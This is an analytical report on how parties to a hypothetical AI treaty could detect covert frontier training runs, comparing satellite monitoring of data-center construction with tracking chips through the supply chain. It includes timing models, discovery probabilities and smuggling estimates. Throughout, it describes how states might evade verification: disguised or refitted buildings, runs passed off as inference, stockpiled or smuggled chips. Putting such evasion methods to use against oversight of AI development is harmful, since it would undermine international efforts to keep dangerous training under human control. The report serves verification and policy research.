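# Detecting covert AI training during data-center construction

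## What a covert training run is and which times matter

In a covert training run, a government or company secretly trains an AI model although an international agreement forbids the training or requires states to report it. At the scale such agreements target, a run needs tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and a site that can house, power and cool them. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to *AI data centers*, a dataset that the research institute Epoch AI compiles from satellite images and permits. Training on the finished cluster then takes weeks to months. Since building takes so much longer than training, the question is which of the two a verifier should watch.

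The question concerns agreements that researchers and politicians have proposed, because as of early December 2026 no treaty in force forbids training runs or limits their size. The Council of Europe's AI convention, opened for signature in September 2024, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States and China have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, as Nautilus noted in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. President Trump announced on 20 November 2026 that he and President Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ (2026), in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, reported that neither the content nor the timing was known. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described one specific result of the two presidents' meeting, that humans should take part in any military decision that uses AI (The Straits Times, *Trump,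 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*), but it appears in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

The White House has an accord with six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) lists its milestones as board committees, external auditors and internal controls. They do not include a limit on training. In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Union went further and asked the United Nations to consider a body that could verify compliance with common standards. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (The Tribune, 2026) notes that neither the United States nor China signed the request.

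Researchers have made more detailed proposals. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews earlier ideas and proposes a treaty built around a compute threshold, a limit on the amount of computation above which special rules apply. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, would gather the vast majority of AI chips into monitored facilities. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also written at MIRI, survey ways to check compliance with such rules. They assume the violator is a state that may spend billions of dollars to evade the checks. Such a state can pay to work faster as well as to hide its work, so the time each stage takes matters a good deal.

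### What a large run needs

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs fit a large body of examples. At each step, software divides a batch of examples among the chips, each chip calculates corrections from its share, and the chips exchange and combine these corrections before the next step begins. Slow connections leave chips idle during the exchange, so developers put the chips for their largest runs into one or a few clusters, which are sets of chips with fast links between them.

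Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives a best guess, with considerable uncertainty, that training at a single site will remain the norm for about two years, partly because every additional site adds points where a run can fail. An agreement could change the incentives. Scher and Thiergart expect large runs to take place in a few large data centers as long as nothing restricts them, but they expect violators of a ban to hide their runs, for instance by spreading the work over many small sites.

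The usual measure of a run's size is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the computers perform. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5×10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, and the figure for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on verification calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for what a model can do. It is imperfect partly because better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed limit on compute becomes less effective over time.

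Stargate Abilene, the Texas site that OpenAI uses, illustrates what a very large cluster requires. It occupies 875 acres, and about 3,000 people were working there in July 2025. Epoch AI puts the cost of construction and computing equipment at $32 billion. The site needs roughly one gigawatt of electricity, which is comparable to Seattle's demand. Part of any site's supply goes to cooling and other services, so facility power, which is all the electricity the site can draw, is larger than IT power, the part that reaches the computers.

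A developer can get the power from the grid, its own plant, or both. Abilene starts on gas generation at the site and adds a grid connection as it grows. The wait between requesting electricity and receiving it, known as time to power, can delay a site whose buildings are ready.

Inside the buildings, chips sit in racks, which are cabinets a little over two meters tall. A current Nvidia rack with 72 AI chips uses more than 100 kilowatts, while racks in ordinary data centers commonly use about 10. Air can't remove enough heat at the higher power density, so AI sites pump liquid through metal plates on the chips and release the heat outdoors through large chillers or cooling towers. The cluster also needs an internal network, backup generators (commonly diesel), and technicians and engineers to keep it running after the builders have left.

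### How long a run lasts

Four quantities determine the length of a run:

run time = total FLOP / (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's maximum speed that goes into useful training work. It stays well below 100 percent because chips wait for data and for one another, and because equipment fails.

A training run of 5×10^26 FLOP would take about 145 days on 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. This assumes that each chip has a maximum speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision and that utilization is 40 percent, so the cluster performs 4×10^19 useful operations per second. With 500,000 chips, the run would take 29 days.

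The number of chips also determines how much electricity the site needs. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW), or 1.3 kilowatts for each chip and the equipment around it. The site's facility power must be at least that high.

| H100 chips | Electricity | Time for 5×10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 26 MW | 723 days |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 145 days |
| 500,000 | 650 MW | 29 days |

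The total energy is about 450 gigawatt-hours in all three rows, so a violator who wants a small, inconspicuous site must accept a longer run. A short run requires a site that draws as much power as a power station's largest customers.

These results depend a fair amount on the assumptions. The run on 100,000 chips takes 193 days at 30 percent utilization and 116 days at 50 percent. The H100 performs 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast, which could nearly halve the time if the developer can train the model at that precision. Utilization tends to fall in very large clusters because more chips have to stay synchronized, so the 29-day estimate is probably too low.

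Analysts can apply the same calculation to other chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI estimates Abilene's planned capacity at 2×10^21 FLOP per second, or about two million H100e. At 40 percent utilization, the whole site could complete the example run in about a week. Developers use such capacity for larger models, and a run five times as large needs five times the computing power to finish in the same number of days.

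### The timing test

Three delays fall between the start of a violation and the action that stops or slows it. Detection lag is the time from the start of a forbidden activity until another party has good evidence of it. The evidence may come from inspectors, whistleblowers or national technical means, which are the satellites and other remote sensors a state uses to check compliance with a treaty without the other side's help. Dispute time runs from the first evidence until the parties, or one government acting alone, conclude that someone has broken a rule. Response time runs from that conclusion until an action stops or delays the activity.

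On the violator's side there are two periods. The construction window lasts from the first visible work on a site until its cluster can start training, and the run time follows. Detection can prevent a forbidden model only if

detection lag + dispute time + response time < construction window + run time

with both sides counted from the first visible work. The end of training is the deadline because the developer then holds a finished model, which is a set of files. A copy can leave the building in which the training took place, and closing the building no longer undoes the run.

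To illustrate the test with invented delays, suppose that good evidence takes 90 days, the dispute another 60 and the response 30, for a total of 180. If a site takes two years to build and then trains for 145 days, the verifier has almost 700 days to spare. But xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days. A violator who matched that speed and then trained for 145 days would leave the verifier a margin of 87 days, and one who also had enough chips to train in 29 days would finish about a month before the response took effect. The case for watching construction therefore depends on how fast a determined builder can work and on how long governments argue, since even a satellite image from the tenth day of digging is of little use if the dispute over it lasts two years.

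Passing the test does not guarantee success, because a model may become dangerous before the planned end of the run, and a developer who has to stop early keeps what the cluster has produced so far. If an agreement set its limit at 10^26 FLOP, the run on 100,000 chips would cross it after 29 days and continue for another 116. A response on day 140 would meet the deadline but achieve very little.

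The agreement's wording also affects the left side of the inequality. If states must declare every new AI site, secret construction is itself a breach, and the dispute can begin before the site is finished. An agreement that only caps training is not breached until the chips are running. By then, the other parties may have excellent pictures of the building and still have to argue about what its owner intends.

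### Three routes to a forbidden run

How much time the verifier has depends on where the violator puts the chips. The most obvious choice is a new secret site. Its builder has to obtain everything on the list above, from land to staff, without declaring it, and the verifier has the whole construction period to detect it. The site could also be in an unusual location. Some have suggested underwater data centers as a means of evasion, but *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) describes their feasibility at the scale of frontier training as still unclear.

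A violator can also hide chips in an existing building, such as a warehouse, a factory or an ordinary data center. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of tens of thousands of data centers worldwide, of which only a small fraction are likely to house AI chips, and they think it is probably too easy to hide AI computers among other computers. Power density is an obstacle, because a hall designed for 10-kilowatt racks cannot take 100-kilowatt racks without new power and cooling equipment. The violator has to refit the hall or space the chips out.

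Spreading the chips over several buildings makes each building less conspicuous. If 100,000 H100s are split evenly among twenty buildings, each holds 5,000 chips and draws about 6.5 MW. The slower links between buildings would lower utilization unless the developer adapted the training method. When the developer uses an existing building, the construction window covers only the refit, some of which takes place indoors. The building may even be part of a declared data center, one its owner has reported to the other parties or to an inspectorate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests design checks, like those the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out at nuclear plants, to make sure that AI data centers contain no hidden rooms for undeclared clusters.

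The remaining route needs no hidden chips. The owner of a declared data center uses its chips for a forbidden training run but says they are doing inference, which means running finished models to answer users' requests. Most chips that run AI models can also train them, as MIRI points out, so counting the chips does not show which they are doing. Detecting this kind of run requires chip-use verification, which checks what known AI chips are computing rather than where they are.

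Watching construction gives no warning of this kind of violation, because the owner built the site openly, perhaps years earlier, and every declaration about the building may have been true. The right side of the inequality is then only the run time, which is 145 days in the example on 100,000 chips and about a week on a cluster with the capacity planned for Abilene. With the invented delays of 180 days, the verifier would be too late in both cases.

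A state could also combine approaches by moving chips from a declared data center to an undeclared building, so that it wouldn't have to buy new ones. Scher and Thiergart want security cameras in declared data centers mainly to make sure that the chips inspectors have counted stay there.

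## The case for looking during construction

A violator who starts from empty land has to build for many months before training can begin. The case for watching construction starts from this delay and has four premises. First, a frontier training run needs a large site. Second, building such a site takes much longer than the run itself. Third, construction leaves physical, commercial and human traces. Fourth, governments can stop an unfinished site more easily than a running one. This section combines premises held by different authors, though someone may have set out the full argument elsewhere.

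The closest thing to a complete argument for looking during construction concerns underwater data centers. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* concludes that a state could perhaps hide one completely while it was operating, but that other states would be much more likely to detect it during construction or maintenance. The paper does not compare the time needed to build such a site with the length of a training run, and it leaves open what governments would do after finding one.

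### The premises and who holds them

Several authors assume that frontier training needs a conspicuous site. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay about a proposed agreement between the United States and China, treats giant data centers as hard to hide because they are the size of small cities and use whole power plants' worth of electricity. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge that outsiders can still find most facilities of 10,000 H100e, which draw about 10 MW, as long as nobody is hiding them. Below that size, detection becomes much harder. But a cluster of 10,000 H100s would need about four years for a run of 5×10^26 FLOP at 40 percent utilization, so staying that small would greatly slow a violator down.

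How well this premise holds depends on where the agreement sets its limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which cap training compute. The cap is 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty, 10^25 in a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10^27 in proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre. The table gives the number of H100s that would reach each cap in 90 days at 40 percent utilization, and the power they would draw at 1.3 kilowatts each.

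| Limit | H100s needed | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 0.4 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 4 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 420 MW |

A violator could break either of the lower limits at a site that satellite analysts would probably overlook. Watching construction is therefore better suited to enforcing a high limit, or to catching a violator who wants a frontier model rather than one just over the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect better algorithms to force limits down over time, which would weaken the premise every year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that spreading training over many small clusters weakens it too. That is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to "hoping to detect secret data centers", although they recommend monitoring both.

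An openly announced project suggests how long an observer can watch construction. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* describes extensive earthworks and structural work in a 22 June 2026 image of Stargate New Mexico, a site planned for OpenAI. No building appeared to be operating, and Epoch AI projected completion in 2028, which leaves at least a year and a half of visible work after the image. A state that builds in a hurry or in secret may need more or less time.

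Building a data center leaves traces in satellite images, permits, and suppliers' records. Epoch AI used satellite images and permits to check the capacity and progress of 13 large American sites when it launched its *Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check because company publications are not enough on their own. Suppliers can also provide evidence, because a data center contains many specialized components besides its chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests looking for signs of hidden sites in suppliers' public statements and private documents, as well as in social media posts and local news.

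Building an underwater cluster can leave strong traces, even though the finished cluster would be invisible to cameras and radar. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables that a large cluster would need. These ships carry transponders, and satellite radar can detect a ship that has switched its transponder off. The underwater study assumes that 20 to 30 shipyards could make the pressure vessels. A verifier would therefore have a short list of ships and shipyards to watch.

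On land, however, the same paper argues that a state could disguise a data center as an ordinary industrial building, with ordinary equipment shipments and workers whom nobody would notice. This would be easier than building underwater because the construction would attract so little attention, though the paper adds that the finished site may be easier to detect than an underwater one. Looking during construction therefore helps most with unusual sites and less with ordinary-looking ones, which a violator is more likely to choose.

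The premise that responding is easier during construction has the least support in this literature. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and don't discuss how to respond. The reasoning is still fairly straightforward. Before the chips arrive, there is not even a partly trained model. Other states can withhold chips or electrical equipment without touching the building. The builder has also spent less, so may be more willing to abandon the project. But an unfinished shell is weaker evidence of a forbidden training run than a working cluster, so a government may hesitate to act even when acting is easy.

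### Two violations and ten methods

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two violations that people discussing AI treaties often treat as one. The first is an unauthorized data center, which breaks rules about the size, form, number or location of computing sites. This violation explicitly includes a data center's "construction or operation". The second is an unauthorized training run, which breaks rules about what developers do with computers, for instance by exceeding a FLOP limit inside a known data center. Nuclear inspectors make a similar distinction. They check states' accounts of material at declared facilities and treat the search for undeclared facilities as a separate task (*Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, 2023).

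Wasil and colleagues then describe ten verification methods. The first two columns of the table below follow their descriptions, and the last is an inference from what each method measures.

| Method | Unauthorized data center | Unauthorized training run | Usable before chips arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Energy monitoring | Yes | Partly, if a known site uses more power than its reports imply | Hardly |
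| Customs data | Yes | No | Yes |
| Financial intelligence | Yes | Indirectly | Yes |
| Data center inspections | Yes | Yes, if chips keep activity logs | Only with access to the site |
| Chip factory inspections | Indirectly, through chip counts | Indirectly, through rules on chip design | No |
| AI developer inspections | No | Yes | Hardly |
| Chip location tracking | Yes | No | No |
| Chip-based reporting | Partly, if too many chips are connected | Yes | No |

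Remote sensing, whistleblowers, customs data and financial intelligence can all be used on an empty building site. Wasil and colleagues class all four as national technical means, a term they use broadly for anything a state can do without the suspect's permission. This is an advantage of looking early, because a violator can refuse inspectors or tamper with chips but can't easily stop others from photographing the site. Contractors and local residents are also possible informants during construction, and most of them have no reason to be near the site once the cluster is running.

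The same paper calls for warnings that are both early and reliable. A warning is early if the other parties learn of the violation before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. The paper notes that an American report on the control of atomic energy discussed such warnings in 1946. Construction clearly offers earlier evidence than training, but the reliability of that evidence is more doubtful, since Wasil and colleagues consider national technical means limited against a concerted attempt at concealment.

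Finding a site can also help inspectors check how it is used. War on the Rocks calls data centers and their power sources "visible physical infrastructure" that an agreement could require to produce logs of their use. On this view, inspectors would search for buildings to learn where to go, then use the logs to check whether anyone has broken the rules.

### Discovery month by month

A simple calculation shows why the length of construction matters so much. Suppose that a verifier discovers secret activity at a constant rate of 0.1 per month, which is roughly a 10 percent chance each month. The rate is invented. The chance of a discovery within a given number of months is then

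P = 1 − exp(−0.1 × months)

where exp(−0.1 × months) is the chance that all those months pass without one. Over 18 months of building, P is 83 percent. Over a training run of three months it is 26 percent, although the verifier is just as skilled and looks just as hard.

The gap widens if discovery has to come early enough for a response. If the dispute takes 60 days and the response another 30, a verifier who discovered a three-month training run on its first day would finish responding only as the run ended, so almost none of the 26 percent chance of discovery is useful. Discovery at any time during the 18 months of construction would still be early enough. If the dispute took a year instead, only discoveries in the first eight months of construction would be early enough, and the chance of discovery in time would fall from 83 to 55 percent. Faster construction also leaves less time for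 discovery. If a builder were as fast as xAI was with Colossus, the chance of discovery before training began would be 33 percent.

A constant rate is unrealistic, though. Groundwork is easy to see but hard to interpret, since a leveled field may become a warehouse. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the key feature distinguishing data centers from other buildings is their cooling equipment, which usually goes in after the structure is up. If analysts could recognize a site only during the last six months of an 18-month build, the chance of discovery would be 45 percent.

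The discovery rate may also jump when the chips start running. BlueDot Impact's *Are you secretly training AI?* proposes looking for large training operations through their heat, power use and network activity, all of which are weak or absent on an unfinished site. If the discovery rate rose to 40 percent a month, three months of training would carry a 70 percent chance of discovery. Most of those discoveries would still come too late to stop the run, but they would matter to a state that fears punishment afterwards.

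Nuclear researchers have built models that don't assume a constant detection rate. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models the chance of detecting a secret nuclear program using an index that changes over time. The chance is 50 percent when the index is zero and rises along an S-shaped curve as the index increases. The paper sets the curve's steepness to match the International Atomic Energy Agency's target of detecting about 90 percent of significant diversions of nuclear material. AI agreements have no comparable target that could be used to calibrate a model of secret data centers.

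Another difficulty is that the traces of construction depend on one another. Suppose that satellites, suppliers and insiders each have a 40 percent chance of exposing a site. The chance that at least one succeeds is 78 percent if the three are independent, but only 40 percent if they always succeed or fail together. The real figure is probably in between, because a good cover story can mislead several observers at once. A state that says it is building a chemical plant has an explanation for the earthworks, the transformers and the hundreds of electricians. But one clue can also make others easier to find, as when a contractor's tip helps satellite analysts decide where to point their cameras.

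Builders also differ in how careful they are. Wasil and colleagues list ways to evade each detection method, such as putting the data center underground or inside a power plant, pumping its heat into a large body of water, buying through shell companies, using older chips and keeping the organization small. Suppose half of all violators are careless and are discovered at a rate of 18 percent a month, while the other half are careful and are discovered at a rate of 2 percent. The average is still 10 percent, but over 18 months the verifier would find 96 percent of the careless builders and only 30 percent of the careful ones. Overall it would find 63 percent, compared with 83 percent if every builder had the average rate. Well-resourced states that break a treaty deliberately are more likely to be in the careful half.

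Even undisguised sites can escape notice if nobody looks hard enough. Epoch AI told 404 Media (*Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*) that many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing power. Epoch's catalog concentrates on large, visible facilities and covers about 15 percent of the world's AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Intelligence services can presumably do better, but public information doesn't show by how much. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out actively concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, and they say their estimates for concealed sites are very uncertain.

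None of this helps with sites that already exist. The underwater study notes that a cable laid before a verification regime begins would leave no distinguishing signal, and the same is true of a building on land. States may negotiate for longer than the 18 months in the example, so a government that expects a treaty could finish a secret site before anyone has agreed to look for it.

### Deterrence

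Watching construction may prevent a violation even if the verifier never finds a site. A government that expects discovery before it gains anything may decide not to begin. In the simplest version, it compares the gain from a successful secret run, G, with the loss if others discover the site in time, L. It starts building only if

(1 − P) × G > P × L

With an 83 percent chance of discovery, building is worthwhile only if the gain is at least about five times the loss. With a 26 percent chance, a gain of just over a third of the loss is enough. The government acts on its own estimate of the chance of discovery, so the verifier has to reveal some of its abilities to deter anyone. This can be difficult because intelligence services often classify their sources, and Wasil and colleagues consider evidence from such sources a poor basis for open discussion between states.

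*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay mainly about checks inside declared data centers, applies similar reasoning to a cheater who must stay hidden. One failure is enough to expose such a cheater, so a verifier can add layers of detection until the risk is no longer worth taking. The same applies to construction. If a state starts three secret sites and each has an independent 83 percent chance of discovery, there is a 42 percent chance that at least one goes undiscovered, but a more than 99 percent chance that the verifier finds at least one. Extra sites therefore help a state that only wants a finished cluster, but increase the risk for a state that must avoid exposure.

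The essay also warns that deterrence weakens when a cheater can pass off an anomaly as a malfunction. A builder has an even better excuse, because the same building could be meant for permitted work. The low cost of stopping an unfinished site also weakens deterrence. If the owner loses only some concrete and a few months, L is small, and the owner may try again elsewhere. Deterrence therefore requires a penalty for secret construction much larger than the value of the abandoned building.

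Reducing what a state could gain from cheating would deter it just as a larger penalty would. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Plan A, estimates that a state which hid 1.5 percent of its chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them, according to Astral Codex Ten. If that is right, a modest chance of discovery each month could be enough to deter the attempt. The estimate assumes that the other 98.5 percent of chips are under joint supervision, so it depends on tracking chips as well as finding buildings.

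### What has to be true

Under the timing test, the usable time for a discovery is the construction window plus the run time, minus the dispute and response times. For an even chance of success, the monthly discovery rate multiplied by the number of usable months must reach about 0.7. That takes seven months at a rate of 10 percent, 14 months at 5 percent, and 35 months at 2 percent.

Evidence can help us estimate both numbers. The usable time depends on how long a site takes to build and how quickly governments act. The rate depends on how visible a site is to observers who do not know where to look, and on how much of that visibility a careful builder can remove. Past secret weapons sites offer some guidance, because their builders also had money, time and strong reasons to hide them.

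Satellites can catch a violation during construction only if the agreement makes undeclared construction a violation and starts observation before the violator builds. Even then, a builder who keeps the discovery rate at 2 percent a month would be hard to catch. With 18 months of construction and three of training, the chance of discovery would be 34 percent, even if the other parties could respond instantly.

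## The case for tracking chips rather than buildings

A careful builder can pass off earthworks, transformers and cooling equipment as parts of a factory, but would find it much harder to explain why a factory needs 100,000 AI chips. Only a handful of firms make these chips, while thousands sell land, concrete and electricity to every kind of industry. Supporters of chip tracking therefore want inspectors to count chips as they leave production and follow them to whatever building they end up in.

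Like buildings, chips have permitted uses, so inspectors who know where the chips are would still have to check what they compute. But a state that wants a secret cluster must first remove its chips from the inspectors' count, and may have to do so long before construction starts.

### From design to delivery

An AI chip consists of a processor and several stacks of fast memory in a single package. Nvidia designs the vast majority of these chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, has about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced processors. A researcher at MIRI says that most AI chips come from versions of one TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run. The plants depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. Two or three companies dominate the market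 for high-bandwidth memory, the type AI chips use. Packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, takes place largely in Taiwan, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025).

| Step | Who does it | What inspectors could count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Mostly Nvidia | Chip designs and the plants licensed to use them | There are no physical goods yet |
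| Fabrication | Mostly TSMC | Silicon wafers going in, working and defective processors coming out | A plant can overstate its defects |
| Memory | Two or three companies | Stacks sold to each packager | Buyers can stockpile stacks in advance |
| Packaging | Mostly plants in Taiwan | Finished chips | Rejected chips may still be usable |
| Servers | Several assemblers, including Supermicro and Dell | Chips received and servers shipped | Staff can falsify the customer |
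| Delivery | Distributors, cloud companies and other buyers | Servers installed at the declared address | Buyers can resell or use shell companies |

Fabrication offers the best place to count, because a plant's output follows from quantities that inspectors can check:

working chips = wafers × chips per wafer × yield

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Suppose a wafer holds 60 chips and the plant reports a yield of 80 percent, or 48 working chips. If the true yield is 85 percent, the plant gets three extra working chips from each wafer. For every million chips it reports, it makes 62,500 unrecorded ones, enough to complete the example run of 5×10^26 FLOP in about 230 days. The numbers are invented, but they show why MIRI's proposal includes cameras, spot checks and supervised disposal of defective parts.

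Memory provides a second check. An H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so those 62,500 processors would need more than 300,000 stacks, and the memory makers' records should show where they went. A plant that lied about its yield would therefore need accomplices at other companies or memory stockpiled before inspections began.

Chips are harder to count after packaging because they pass through more hands. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, so each was small enough to go unnoticed among ordinary trade. In a Florida case, prosecutors said that two men used a fake realty company in Tampa as a front, and that 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, reached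 China within about four months (Fortune, 2026).

Comparing chip deliveries with installed chips can expose larger gaps. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's own survey of its sites found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000. The evidence for this gap of roughly 50,000 chips comes from reporters rather than a court. An inventory like this can show that chips are missing, but not where they are.

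The chokepoints are also weaker in China, the country the United States would most want to inspect. China has its own chip designers, including Huawei, and its own advanced manufacturer, SMIC. MIRI's researcher acknowledges that this supply chain already produces some notable AI chips. An American inspector would need access to SMIC's plants to count those chips, just as a Chinese inspector would need access to the plants that supply Nvidia. Without that access, each side could count only the chips its rival imports.

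### Chips set aside in advance

Advocates of chip tracking have a strong objection to relying on construction monitoring. A state can acquire chips before an agreement takes effect, or smuggle them afterwards, and install them in an existing building. The verifier then has no groundwork to photograph and perhaps no new building to find.

Suppose a state has hidden 500,000 H100e and needs 60 days to refit an old factory. Training takes another 29 days, so the violation ends 89 days after work on the building starts. If detection, dispute and response take 180 days, as assumed earlier, the other parties would act three months after the run had ended. The other parties would have far more time if an inventory exposed the missing chips a year before the refit.

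Companies have already stockpiled components in anticipation of restrictions. *The H20 Problem*, a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that Huawei collected processors and high-bandwidth memory before American export controls took effect. TSMC also made more than three million advanced processors for Chinese firms, some of them in violation of American rules. Stored components are easier to hide than a cluster because they need no power or cooling. A government that expected a treaty could stockpile them during the negotiations.

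Inspectors arriving after the agreement would have to reconstruct where existing chips went. Public records would give them a rough start. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates sales and assigns chips to companies using earnings statements, analysts' figures and news reports, but warns that its estimates are no substitute for proprietary research. Governments could demand the manufacturers' sales ledgers, but even those identify only the recorded customer, who may be a smuggler.

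### How many chips have already slipped through

American export controls are the best available test of how well governments can track chips, because smugglers have spent years trying to evade them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents reached China illegally through the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total computing power for AI and 3 percent of the world's. It is based on analysis of the trade from both ends.

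At the exporting end, the researchers collected indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025 covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for most of these. Prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company, and the missing Megaspeed chips make up most of the remainder. The researchers then discounted the total for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, and scaled it up for unreported smuggling. This gives a median estimate of about 530,000 H100e.

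The estimate from the Chinese end multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and adds chips that buyers import themselves, which never appear on the resale market. Its median is about 700,000 H100e. The combined estimate gives more weight to the exporting end, where indictments contain specific quantities.

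The two results agree fairly well, but both depend on guesses about what remains hidden. The export-side estimate assumes that public cases cover about a quarter of the trade. Nobody has measured that share for chips, so Epoch AI drew partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators have found 80 percent of the trade, the total is not much above the alleged cases, but if they have found 10 percent, most of China's AI computing power could be contraband.

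Other researchers have reached broadly similar figures. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, estimated the cumulative total at 452,000 H100e, with a range from 194,000 to 1.3 million. He built on an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Epoch AI also drew on that earlier work for its model of the resale market, so the three estimates are not independent.

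This record is an uncertain guide to what would happen under a treaty. Chinese law does not forbid the sale of these chips, so sellers could advertise them and talk to journalists. A treaty signed by China would drive that market underground or close it. The smuggled chips also went to many buyers, some of whom ordered 200 or 300 at a time, whereas a covert project needs a large stock under one owner. But a government running such a project could use its intelligence services and customs officers to help the smugglers.

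The record is less encouraging about speed. Epoch AI explains that detecting smuggling is easier than intercepting it, because one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments. Late discovery helps prosecutors, but a verifier needs to know about the chips before training ends. In the Supermicro case, American officials had put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the indictment became public. Governments can act on such knowledge in private, but they would need evidence they could share to convince other parties to a treaty that someone had broken it.

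### How many chips could escape an agreement

MIRI's researcher expects an agreement to cover the vast majority of existing chips and nearly all new ones. He guesses 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape it, but says nobody knows. Some states might hide chips beforehand, and others might buy many gaming chips and modify them for AI, although he thinks the gaming chips scheme would be easy to detect.

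The top of this range is lower than Epoch AI's median for chips smuggled to China alone, so the guess depends on inspectors recovering much of what smugglers have already moved. This may be reasonable, because MIRI's plan is premised on governments fearing advanced AI enough to accept intrusive inspections and threaten force against those who refuse. With less determined governments, the number would probably be higher.

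The most detailed plan for finding the chips is in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the July 2026 scenario that contains Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. Buyers of more than 10,000 H100e declare their purchases, and chip plants and other suppliers declare their sales, so analysts can compare the lists. Within a year, officials account for the chips of every company with more than about 2,800 H100e, or 0.001 percent of the world's supply. According to Hamamoto's column on the plan, *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), about 1 percent of sales remain untraced at that point, mainly because smugglers kept no records of their customers and owners scrapped old chips.

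Officials in the scenario later find half of that 1 percent in data centers they identify from satellite images. They then offer money and amnesty to anyone who turns in the rest. So even a plan based on counting chips needs someone to look for buildings when sales records don't show where the chips are.

The better-known figure of 98.5 percent comes from Astral Codex Ten, which applies it both to existing chips in general and to China's chips in particular. The project's analysis of covert programs, as a reader quotes it in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, gives an 80 percent chance that a Chinese effort could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power. China held about 9 percent of the world's supply at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's figures, so 1.4 percent of the world's supply would have been about 15 percent of China's. An inspector who had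 located 98.5 percent of all chips could therefore still have missed a large part of one country's stock.

That analysis assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement, that both governments act competently, and that the United States never obtains "unambiguous evidence" of a violation. The median amount diverted is 1.5 million H100e, though according to a reply in the same discussion, this figure does not yet account for the chance of detection. The hidden stock would be roughly half a percent of the world supply in 2029, which the scenario's thresholds imply is about 280 million H100e.

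This percentage looks optimistic because smugglers had already moved about 3 percent of the world's supply to China by the end of 2025. If the same share were missing in 2029, that would be 8.4 million H100e. But if smuggling stopped now, the 660,000 H100e already moved would be only about 0.2 percent of the 2029 supply. The forecast therefore depends on how well governments control exports in the years before the agreement, when they have the fewest inspection powers. Members of the forecasting team report that they had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

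### Whether a hidden stock is dangerous

The AI Futures Project estimates that a hidden stock of chips would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the estimate, argued in an interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that about 99 percent of AI computing power sits in large data centers whose owners could declare them, and that a project running on smuggled chips could not keep up.

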